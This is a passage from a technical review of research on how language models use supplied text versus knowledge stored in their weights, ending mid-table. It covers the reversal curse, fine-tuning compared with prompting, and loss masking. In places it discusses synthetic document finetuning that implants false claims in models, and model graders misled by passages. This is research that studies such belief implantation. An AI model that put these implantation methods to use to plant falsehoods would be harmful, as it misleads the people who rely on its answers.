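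A model might also be able to discount a claim based on when it learned it. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on six similar datasets, one after another. A probe of the model's internal activity could distinguish names learned early from names learned late with about 90% accuracy. With further training, the model could report the stage with about 80% accuracy. If recently learned claims often turned out to be wrong, a model could in principle use this signal to discount them, even when the documents had no warning or source. The experiment shows that the signal exists, but not that models use it this way.

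## The same statement in the prompt and in the training data

After training on a document, a model no longer has access to the text. A warning or a publisher's name in the document can affect a later answer only through the changes that training made to the weights. When the document is in the prompt, the model processes the warning and the name together with the rest of the text and the question.

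The mechanism that makes this possible is attention. At each position, the model works out how relevant every earlier token is and combines information from those tokens accordingly:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information the model computed at token $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ takes from it. If a question follows the baking document, the shares depend on the question, so one about temperature can draw on "450" and one about who gave the advice can draw on the publisher's name.

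For a document $d$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the two cases are

$$p_\theta(a \mid d, q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(a \mid q)$$

On the left, the document is in the prompt and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, so its effect ends with the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. On the right, training on the document has changed the weights by $\Delta\theta$, and the document is no longer in the prompt. Training made that change to increase the probability of the document's tokens, before anyone asked the question.

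### A fact learned in one direction

The difference is clearest in the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 facts and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases.

When a question followed the order used in training, the largest model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, the model was right at most 0.1% of the time. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reversed fact even weakly. But models can reverse such a statement when it is in the prompt.

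The loss gives a likely reason. The sentence about Barrington trains the model to predict the film from her name. Asking who directed the film requires

$$p_\theta(\text{Daphne Barrington} \mid \text{the director of 'A Journey Through Time' is})$$

and this probability appears nowhere in the loss on that sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same point. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about the film to the model's representation of Barrington without doing the opposite.

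Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this by changing what the model had to predict. They placed a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence. If the name was blank, the model had to predict it with the film already in its context. This raised a small Gemma 3 model's accuracy on reversed questions about the celebrity facts to 45.0%, from almost zero with ordinary next-token training. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy was 0%.

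Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts, though a more complicated connection could still exist.

### The same documents in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on a wider range of inferences. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the whole set into its prompt. The facts in the documents were invented, and most of the key words were nonsense, so the model could not know the answers from pretraining.

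| Training text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | Identify the name from the description | Nearly perfect from the prompt, near zero after fine-tuning |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", in ten examples each | Choose the correct reversal | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Choose the conclusion from six statements | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
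| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects | Rephrasings, reversals, deductions and nearly unknown categories | Prompt moderately better overall |

For the largest sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents into the prompt, because the articles repeated many facts and longer prompts made the model perform worse. The prompt therefore did not exactly match the training data.

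The test offered four names, so guessing would give 25%, about what the original model scored. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always chose names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence. Its score therefore reflects a bias towards those names as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

Fine-tuning did better when other facts supported the same answer. In the articles, nonsense words replaced the terms of a real hierarchy in which, for example, dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may fail to reverse the sentence, but it can still connect eagles with birds if it has also read that eagles have wings. Fine-tuning alone scored above chance on these reversals. Some deductions also match the associations between words, which may be why fine-tuning partly succeeded with the premises.

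Neither fine-tuning on the documents nor putting them in the prompt worked well when they gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to. A smaller version of Gemini also benefited less from having the text in the prompt, and on some tests, including deductions, it did better after fine-tuning. Nonsense words may also have held back the prompted model, since its score fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

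These experiments used only Gemini 1.5 models, but Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap in Qwen 2.5 models. They wrote 75 hypothetical news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and for one question the models had to compute the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with at least 3 billion weights answered the questions well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after simple fine-tuning on it.

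### Knowledge that a question does not reach

A model can fail to answer a question even when it has learned the fact and knows how to make the inference. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, illustrate this with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle":

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
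| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 20,000 facts about invented entities and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The models could recall those 200 facts and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the missing reversals. A model trained with retrieved documents in its prompt answered most of these questions correctly when the prompt included the relevant training document along with some irrelevant ones.

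Giving the model the right document worked well only if some training texts contained a fact and its reverse together. Without such texts, accuracy was about 12%. So the model also has to learn from training how to use a prompt.

### Writing the inferences into the training data

If a model can draw an inference from a document in its prompt, it can also write that inference down for later training. In the Gemini experiments, Lampinen and colleagues generated extra training text by asking a model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, and by giving it the whole training set and asking for the consequences of one document. Fine-tuning on the original and extra text together did much better than fine-tuning on the original alone, and often better than prompting. The extra text turned implied facts into tokens that the model had to predict, without adding outside facts about the invented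 world.

SDF does something similar, because the model that writes the documents states many consequences of the false claim in different words and orders. A model trained on those documents may therefore reason well with the claim partly because the model that wrote them had already made some of the inferences.

How the extra text is arranged also matters. If one training example contains the same fact in several forms, the first form makes the later ones easy to predict. Lampinen and colleagues got better results by splitting such documents into separate sentences, although splitting documents without the extra text sometimes made results worse.

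Park and colleagues found a stronger version of this problem. They had a model write questions about each news item and answer them with the news in its prompt. Training on these questions and answers alone brought the larger models close, in mathematics and coding, to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. But when the news stayed in the conversation during training, the models learned almost nothing they could use without it.

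Park and colleagues think the news already made the answers easy to predict, which left the model little to learn. This supports the copying explanation for why an instruction to pretend prevented SDF from implanting a claim, though they did not test such an instruction.

### Where fine-tuning does better

Fine-tuning works better than prompting on some tasks. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial grammars to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. A grammar is a set of rules for producing strings of tokens, such as digits. Each model received example strings either as training data or in its prompt, with no instructions.

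The researchers then tested whether the model gave new valid strings a lower loss than strings with a single error. Scores ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. With enough training examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the model families' averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning usually scored higher even when the number of examples was the same. Three of the models with about 7 billion weights did nearly as well from the prompt.

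Prompting also depended more on which tokens the grammar used, and it worked worst with tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining. On strings from altered grammars, the two modes performed about equally, and both did well only on the grammar closest to the original.

These results are compatible with the Gemini experiments. The training loss rewarded the kind of prediction needed for a new string from the same grammar, but not the kind needed for a reversed fact. The altered grammars test something different, because the examples do not imply the changed rules, and even a model that reasoned perfectly about its prompt could not deduce them. Ghosh and colleagues tested only syntax, and only models without instruction tuning.

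### When the prompt contradicts the weights

The invented facts in these experiments did not contradict anything the model had already learned. A baking document that gives 450°F does, and earlier research disagreed about whether a model follows the document or its training in such cases. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the earlier experiments had put models in different situations. To test this, he asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and supplied a one-sentence false answer to each. For example, one sentence named David Nutter as the director of *Supercock*, a film that Gus Trikonis directed.

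The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last two rows come from a subset of 100 questions.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then question | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| Model has already given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| Told to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
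| Told to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 50.6% | 70.8% |

The instruction had the largest effect. How well known the subject was also affected Claude, which, after giving its own answer, switched to the false one for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects but 71.7% of the best known. Gemini's rate hardly varied with how well known the subject was.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop in the second row to the model having already committed to an answer. When he instead told the models in a single message what they had said before, Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 94.2% and 98.2% of the time. But in the version with a real earlier answer, he also told the models that a "new source disagrees", which may have made them more cautious. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of commitment.

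Longer passages are harder for models to ignore. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified the answer a model consistently gave to a question, then supplied a passage that agreed with it, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a question about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the contradicting explanation might be the planet's gravity (plausible) or a dance party (absurd).

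A contradiction between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the task was only to copy an answer from the passage. When the task was to answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Despite instructions to ignore their memory, models also made more mistakes when they had to answer from a passage that contradicted it.

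GPT-5.5 resisted false sentences much better in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but his prompt warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues also chose questions with more than one acceptable answer, which probably made it easier for a passage to change the model's answer. Repeating the passage made models rely on it more when they were supposed to use it, and interfered little when they were supposed to answer from memory.

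The same conflict can affect a model that grades answers. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o had to check whether an answer agreed that people can treat a toothache at home. It marked the answer wrong because the answer also recommended motor oil, as the supplied passage did. Many SDF experiments rely on model graders, so some of their scores could contain similar errors.

### Following a claim and accepting it

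When a user asks what temperature a document recommends, "450°F" can be the correct answer even if the document is wrong. A model that gives this answer has followed the document's claim but has not necessarily accepted it. A model that accepted the claim would also use it when the task doesn't call for it, for example when the user asks for the right baking temperature rather than the one in the document.

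By this standard, Claude rarely accepted the false sentences about films and books. It repeated them every time it was told to use only the document, but 7.6% of the time when it was told to use its own knowledge and the same sentence was still in the prompt. DeepSeek repeated them 70.8% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. This is harder to interpret, because DeepSeek may have accepted many of the sentences or may be worse at following the instruction.

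A model's internal activity doesn't settle the question either. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included training examples from a conversation in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, to keep the probe from merely detecting which answer the user expected.

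The researchers then gave the model a scripted conversation in which an AI system praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's readings on questions about chakras reversed, so false answers now scored as true. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

Another experiment suggests that the conversation had not changed the model's beliefs. In a scripted debate between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A change of role explains this better than a change of belief that reverses every turn. This explanation also fits the results for system prompts, where models abandoned many prompted claims after one sceptical instruction but kept those learned through SDF.

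The readings changed much less after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story does not give the model the same role to play, and the prompt still contained the fictional framing when the model answered.

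## Why instruction tuning can teach a model to use supplied text

Pretrained models can already copy a number from their prompt, because copying helps them predict documents. Instruction tuning therefore mostly changes how strongly a model relies on supplied text, which matters most when the text contradicts what the model has learned. Whether that reliance grows depends on whether the supplied text helps predict the responses in the instruction-tuning data.

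### Copying helps with many examples, storing with one

Suppose a training example contains a passage that gives 450°F for cakes, a question about the temperature and the response "450". The loss covers only the response. The model computes a score $z_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

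If $a$ is the correct token, the loss is $-\log p_a$, and its gradient with respect to the scores is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a} = p_a - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j \;\text{ for every other token}$$

A training step therefore raises the score of "450" in proportion to $1-p_a$, the error on that token. If the passage raises the probability of "450" to 0.98, the error is 0.02. If the example has no passage and the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01, the error is 0.99, about fifty times larger. The gradient for every weight comes from these errors, so once the model can find the answer in the passage, training does little to store that answer in the weights.

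If every example in a run has a helpful passage, the model does not necessarily learn fifty times less, because common optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The ratio matters more in a mixed run, where the examples with large errors dominate the updates.

The calculation also doesn't explain how a model reaches a probability of 0.98. While the probability is still low, training can raise it by storing the fact or by strengthening the model's use of passages. Storing the fact helps with questions about cakes, while strengthening the use of passages helps with every example whose answer is in its passage, whatever the subject.

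A toy model shows how quickly this difference adds up. Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer in example $i$ are

$$s_i = b + c + m_i$$

where $b$ is the starting value, $c$ is a weight for copying that all the examples share, and $m_i$ is a weight that stores the answer to example $i$ alone. Both weights start at zero. With $N$ different facts, each pass through the data pushes $c$ upward $N$ times and each $m_i$ once, so storage accounts for only $1/(N+1)$ of the change. The table starts from a probability of 0.01 and trains until the model gives 0.98 with the passage.

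| Different facts in training | Share of the change due to copying | Probability of the answer without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

Forty thousand examples about a single claim would still belong in the top row, because they all train the same stored fact. In a real network, facts share weights with each other and with the copying mechanism, so the two are never separated this cleanly. The toy model only shows why training on varied passages and answers should favour copying.

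### The same training with and without passages

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, using three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The training data was 29,000 examples from Self-RAG, a dataset that adds relevant passages to ordinary instruction data. They trained one version of each model with the passages and another without them. In both cases, the loss covered only the response.

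They then asked questions from eleven datasets, each with a passage in the prompt. In one dataset, a conflict test based on Natural Questions, the passage contradicts what the model probably learned in pretraining, and the answer in the passage counts as correct.

| Pretrained model | All datasets, trained without passages | All datasets, trained with passages | Conflict test, trained without passages | Conflict test, trained with passages |
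|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The average gain was 5.5 points across all the datasets and about 15 points on the conflict test. It was only 2 points on a dataset with complex, interrelated passages, so the training apparently helped more with contradictions than with difficult reading. But the Llama 2 model lost almost 10 points on one dataset of simple facts, and the Qwen model lost 6 on one that requires combining several facts.

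Models trained with passages also attended more to the passage when answering. Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the text received the most attention at each token of the models' answers. In models trained with passages, it was the passage for 60.6% of tokens. In models trained without them, it was the passage for 23.6% of tokens and the model's own earlier output for 51.1%. Adding a passage to the prompt also changed internal activity much more in a model trained with passages than in one trained without them.

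The habit also carried over to images. The researchers built a system around each language model to answer questions about pictures, and gave all the systems the same training on images. The systems whose language model had trained with passages scored 18.1 points higher on a test that heavily penalised invented details, but less than a point higher on a test of whether objects are present. The passages could not have taught a model what is in a particular photograph, so at least part of what the models learned was more general than the facts in their training data.

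When questions came without a passage, the models trained with passages did worse than the models trained without them. The two groups scored practically the same on seven tests of general language understanding (68.4 against 68.2), so the worse results did not come from a general loss of ability.

As the proportion of training examples with passages rose from 0% to 100%, answers to prompts with a passage generally improved and answers to prompts without one got slightly worse. An even mix gave the best balance. Keeping two separate models and choosing between them according to whether the prompt had a passage worked a little better than training a single model on a mixture, with an average score of 56.7 against 55.6.

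All of this depends on the passages being relevant. The advantage of training with passages narrowed as the researchers added more retrieved passages to the prompt, up to 20. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model strongly inclined to follow its context is also easier to distract.

### False answers with a passage to copy from

If a model scores lower on questions without a passage, it could have stored less during training, or it could be making less use of what it already knew. Lee and colleagues investigated this with false answers. For each training example, GPT-4o invented a plausible wrong answer, or flipped the answer if the question was true-or-false, and wrote a Wikipedia-style passage of about 100 words to support it. A fresh session of GPT-4o then had to confirm that the passage supported the wrong answer.

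The researchers trained one model on the false answers with their passages and another on the false answers alone, then tested both on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts. Without a passage in the prompt, the model trained on the false answers alone gave them more often and had lost more of its original knowledge, although the model trained with passages had also absorbed some of the falsehoods. When the prompt included a passage, the model trained with passages followed it more than the other model did, whether the passage was true or false.

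Both models were trained to predict false answers, with the loss computed only on the response, but just one was given passages that contained the answers.

Park and colleagues found a more extreme version of this when they left the invented news in the training conversations. They call it contextual shadowing, because a fact that appears early in a text weakens what the model learns from later sentences that use it. With 1,024 short conversations per news item, the effect occurred at every model size from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, whether the assistant answered questions about the news, paraphrased it or described its consequences.

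The news itself should have had a training signal, because the assistant stated it at the start of each conversation and the loss covered everything the assistant wrote. This makes the result seem odd at first, but the simple fine-tuning had shown that stating the news was not enough to teach its consequences.

Lee and colleagues' models did store some of the false answers despite the passages. This may be because Lee and colleagues asked for those answers directly, while Park and colleagues mostly asked questions that required inferences. A model might store enough to pass the first kind of test but not the second.

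Park and colleagues point out that scientific papers and textbooks often define a term and then use it for many pages. If contextual shadowing applies there too, training on whole documents may be an inefficient way to teach their content. They also noticed that as models learned the news, they sometimes got worse at answering questions with the news in the prompt, though longer training often restored this ability. They could not identify the cause.

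Developers who want a model to store a text can remove it from the training examples. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes context distillation, in which a model learns to produce, without seeing a text, the outputs it would have produced with the text in its context. If those outputs include the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the model can't copy the number and has to get it from its weights. Park and colleagues' successful training on questions and answers was a simple version of this method.

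### The chat format and the mask

Slocum and colleagues trained one model on both the user's and the assistant's turns in synthetic chats, and another on only the assistant's replies. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the chat format from the effect of masking the user's turns.

When the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's turns, training on chats implanted false claims as effectively as training on documents. Computing the loss only on the assistant's replies weakened the effect, but chats still implant a falsehood if the replies assert it.

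It is less clear why the user's turn matters. In the chat about professional cake baking, the user mentions "critical temperature standards" but gives no number. Learning to predict such a question might strengthen the connection between professional baking and temperature. Other users' messages may mention parts of the false story. Training on those messages would teach the story directly, while masking them would still let the model partly predict the reply from them. Or the masked chats may have had too few tokens in the loss. Slocum and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

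Lee and colleagues varied the loss mask on passages rather than questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with the passage either in the user's request or in the response, just before the sentence it supports, and they either included the passage in the loss or masked it.

| Position of the passage | Passage counted in the loss? | Average over eleven datasets | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | Not applicable | 57.7 | 60.7 |
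| In the request | Yes | 50.3 | 33.6 |
| In the request | No | 61.2 | 72.1 |
| In the response | Yes | 55.9 | 47.0 |
| In the response | No | 61.5 | 72.3 |

The position of the passage made almost no difference as long as the passage was masked from the loss. With the passage in the request, including it in the loss cut the score on the conflict test by more than half. The models trained to predict the passages were worse at following a passage than the model trained without any.

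Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the passage stores its content, while one trained to predict only the answer learns to use the passage. In line with this, the models trained with masked passages lost their advantage when test questions came without a passage, doing no better than the others or slightly worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), presents training with masked passages as a method in its own right.

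But storage alone doesn't explain why training a model to predict passages made it so much worse at reading them. Passages are probably longer than responses, so counting them in the loss may leave the responses with only a small part of it. Shi and colleagues often got better models when they counted the whole request, so doing this doesn't always make a model worse. The harm might depend on how much of the request is reference text.

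The mask can also change what a model learns from documents in pretraining. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) inserted database lookups into about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. For example, where an article gave Napoleon's date of birth, the training text contained a query for the date, followed by the value the database returned. The loss covered the query but not the returned value, so the model learned to write the query without learning to produce the date.

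A model with 382 million weights trained this way wrote much more accurate biographies than an ordinary model of the same size. A trusted source supported about 32% of its factual statements, against 14% for the ordinary model and 34% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. Both small models did about equally well on language tasks that depend less on specific facts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning to look up facts is easier than memorising them.

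However, the ordinary model was trained on text without any lookups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask. Isolating it would require a third model, trained on the same lookups with the returned values included in the loss. The experiment still shows that training on documents alone, without instructions or a chat format, can teach a model to rely on supplied facts.

### Supporting, irrelevant and misleading documents

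The usefulness of the supplied text can change while the loss mask stays the same. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five Qwen3 models with LoRA on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came after eight one-sentence documents, and the loss covered only the answer. In one condition, all eight documents supported the correct answer. In another, all eight came from a different subject, such as medicine for a question about law.

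The researchers then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, misleading documents or no documents. The table gives the average accuracy over the four subjects for the smallest and largest models. With misleading documents, a model gets credit only for giving the true answer, whereas in Lee and colleagues' conflict test it got credit for following the document.

| Model | Documents in fine-tuning | Test without documents | Test with supporting documents | Test with misleading documents |
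|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | Not fine-tuned | 23.4% | 60.7% | 15.3% |
| 0.6 billion weights | Irrelevant | 28.6% | 47.7% | 25.6% |
| 0.6 billion weights | Supporting | 23.2% | 73.8% | 8.9% |
| 14 billion weights | Not fine-tuned | 63.5% | 85.4% | 36.9% |
| 14 billion weights | Irrelevant | 64.7% | 86.3% | 43.0% |
| 14 billion weights | Supporting | 58.4% | 89.8% | 28.5% |

Training with supporting documents made every model better at using good documents and easier to mislead with bad ones. Training with irrelevant documents made every model harder to mislead, and so did training on the questions alone. The format, questions and mask were the same for both kinds of document, so the models learned to follow documents only when doing so helped them predict the answers. Reliance on context can also fall during instruction tuning when the model can get the training answers from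 other sources.

The models had always seen eight documents in training, so the drop on questions without documents might have come from the change in format. Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this by putting eight irrelevant documents before the test questions. This did not help the models trained with supporting documents, whose accuracy remained 3.7 to 7.5 points below that of the models trained with irrelevant ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the models trained with supporting documents had stored less in their weights.

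All five models trained with supporting documents did slightly worse on questions without documents than they had before any fine-tuning. A weak push towards storing new facts can't fully explain this, because it would leave a model's performance roughly unchanged. Some of the models' existing knowledge must have become weaker, or harder to retrieve without a document.

None of the training documents was misleading, so the models had no examples to teach them when to distrust one. Even training on examples that require both the supplied text and the model's memory may not teach it to choose well between them. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned a small model on questions with counterfactual premises. The model learned to use the premise in its answers, but it did badly when the premise was irrelevant and it should have answered from memory.

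### Where the change happens in the network

Each layer of these models has attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Earlier research links the feed-forward networks to stored facts. If training with supporting documents encourages a model to copy facts rather than store them, it should shift the training signal towards attention.

Uzunoglu and colleagues measured this by dividing the size of the gradient in the feed-forward networks by its size in attention. The ratio was lower with supporting documents than with no documents in all 20 combinations of model and subject.

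They then fine-tuned three of the smaller models with supporting documents, changing either only attention or only the feed-forward networks. The attention-tuned models scored 2 to 9 points higher than the feed-forward-tuned models when given supporting documents, and 6 to 12 points lower when given misleading ones. Without documents, the two differed by only 2 or 3 points, and the difference was statistically clear for just one model. This is better evidence than the ratio because the researchers controlled which part changed. It supports the link between attention and following context more strongly than the link between feed-forward networks and storage.

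Fine-tuning may largely adjust a mechanism that pretraining has already built. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) fine-tuned models to answer either from the context or from prior knowledge, as instructed. In each model, a single direction of internal activity in one layer encoded which source the model was following. Adjusting activity along that direction could also control which source related models used without this fine-tuning, including models that had only been pretrained. If ordinary instruction tuning adjusts the same mechanism, that would explain how examples about one set of facts can change a model's use of passages about other facts.

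### When the context offers an easier solution

A longer context never increases the minimum amount of information that the weights must hold. Let $I_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights can contain if the model reads $k$ tokens of context and its average error must not exceed $\rho$. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that for any longer context of $m$ tokens,

$$I_m(\rho) \le I_k(\rho)$$

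The result holds because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and do whatever the other model did, so it needs no more stored information. A solution with less in the weights may therefore exist, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

To study when training teaches a model to use its context, the researchers trained very small models from scratch on four kinds of task: operations on bit strings, rearrangements of letters, single-digit arithmetic, and a cipher that shifts every digit by the same amount. Each training example contained worked demonstrations followed by a final problem, and the loss covered only its answer. At test time, the demonstrations followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. A model that had stored the rule should do equally well in both cases.

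On the bit and letter tasks, models trained with more demonstrations depended on them more, and wrong demonstrations eventually reduced their performance nearly to chance. The number of demonstrations made no difference on digit arithmetic, and on the cipher it mattered only at the longest context. The bit-task result held when every model received the same number of demonstrations at test time.

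They explain the difference by how complex a solution the model has to learn. Their indirect measure is the average size of the gradient over the $T$ steps of training:

$$G_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_t \rVert$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on the final problem at step $t$ and $k$ is the length of the context. Earlier theoretical work connects smaller gradients during training with simpler learned functions. As the number of demonstrations grew, $G_k$ fell clearly for the bit and letter tasks but not for the other two. On this view, a model comes to depend on its context when the context offers a simpler solution than storing the rule.

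The pattern fits, but with only four tasks it is no more than suggestive. Gradient size is also an ambiguous measure of simplicity. The gradient shrinks whenever the model predicts the answer well, as the softmax calculation shows, so a falling average could just mean that the demonstrations made the answers easier to predict from early in training. That would still favour copying, but it wouldn't show that copying is the simpler function.

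The same trade-off may affect ordinary pretraining on documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the context window, which is how much text a model can read at once. Scores on closed-book questions rose until the window reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined. When the researchers filled the long windows with short pieces of unrelated books, the models' text prediction neither improved at first nor declined later, so both changes depended on related text, not just length.

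One explanation is that the models stored less because their input included more of each book. Another is that they had adapted to long inputs, while the test questions averaged only 65 tokens. The best window was longer for tests with longer texts, which gives the second explanation some support.

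## When instruction tuning weakens the use of context

General-purpose instruction datasets combine examples where the response depends on a supplied passage, many with no passage, and others where the passage only repeats what the model already knows. Lee and colleagues found that training on helpful passages can make a model follow its context more. The usual mixture can also have this effect at first, but further training on it can then reverse the gain.

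### A rise and then a fall

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, measured context reliance every 50 steps during instruction tuning instead of only at the end. They trained three pretrained models, Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B, on three public instruction datasets called TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, for up to two passes over the data. They wrote or adapted three tests in which the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining:

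- Biographies of 500 real people, in which a program has swapped the names. One text credits the physicist Enrico Fermi with painting the *Mona Lisa*.
- 400 questions about invented world events. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat.
- Requests to give a famous saying the wrong ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

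When the researchers trained Llama 2 on TULU, its context reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. It rose from 40% to almost 90% on the world events before declining, and from 40% to 70% on the sayings. The same rise and fall appeared across the models and datasets. It also appeared when the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and when they prompted the model to answer only from the supplied text.

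Meanwhile the models' average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving. One of these, SQuAD, is a reading test whose answers all appear word for word in a passage. But its passages are mostly true, so a model that increasingly answers from memory can still do well. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would have missed the decline.

Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain the decline, because context reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, when the model had not yet been trained on any example twice.

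### Which examples cause the fall

In a test about capital cities, context reliance still rose and then fell during instruction tuning after Goyal and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that named a country or its capital, about 5% of the data. This suggests that the fall wasn't simply caused by the model learning facts that contradicted the test passages.

They then kept only the Alpaca examples with an input text, about 30% of the total. The decline remained, so examples without an input text can't be the whole cause. Training on SQuAD alone also produced the decline, which is more surprising because every SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

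Their final explanation is that many passages are redundant because the model already knows the answer. Redundancy can also arise within a response. Suppose the request is to list a country's five top goalscorers, and the context is the name of the country. During training, the model predicts each name with the correct earlier names in its input, so after the first player it can infer the country from those names without using the context.

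To test this, the researchers measured how well the model predicted each response with the passage removed, and discarded the quarter of examples it predicted best. With the remaining examples, context reliance barely fell on either Alpaca or SQuAD. Discarding a random quarter would be a useful comparison, since the filter may also remove examples that are easy for other reasons. Training on the filtered Alpaca data also led to lower benchmark scores than training on the full set.

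### Why the fall comes later

At the start of instruction tuning, a model that neglects its context has a high loss on the examples that need the passage, so these dominate the gradient and the model learns to use the passage. Once it does this well, the loss on those examples is low. The examples it could answer from memory then have more influence, and they train it to rely on memory.

It isn't obvious why an example should push a model away from a passage that contains the right answer. Goyal and colleagues show how this can happen in a model with one layer and one attention head. It reads a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Let $\alpha$ be the share of attention on the context, with the rest on the subject. The context alone would give the right answer a score of $u_c$, and the subject alone, which stands for memory, a score of $u_s$. The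 two combine as

$$z = \alpha u_c + (1-\alpha)u_s$$

Under the paper's assumptions, each training example pushes attention towards the context in proportion to

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-p)(u_c-u_s)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. The sign depends only on which source is stronger. Attention shares add up to one, so looking at a weaker source, even a correct one, dilutes the stronger one.

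Suppose the right answer competes with 20 others whose scores stay at zero. The context gives the right answer a score of 4, and memory gives it 0 for an unknown fact and 6 for a familiar one.

| Stage and type of example | Attention on the context | Probability of the right answer | Push towards the context |
|---|---|---|---|
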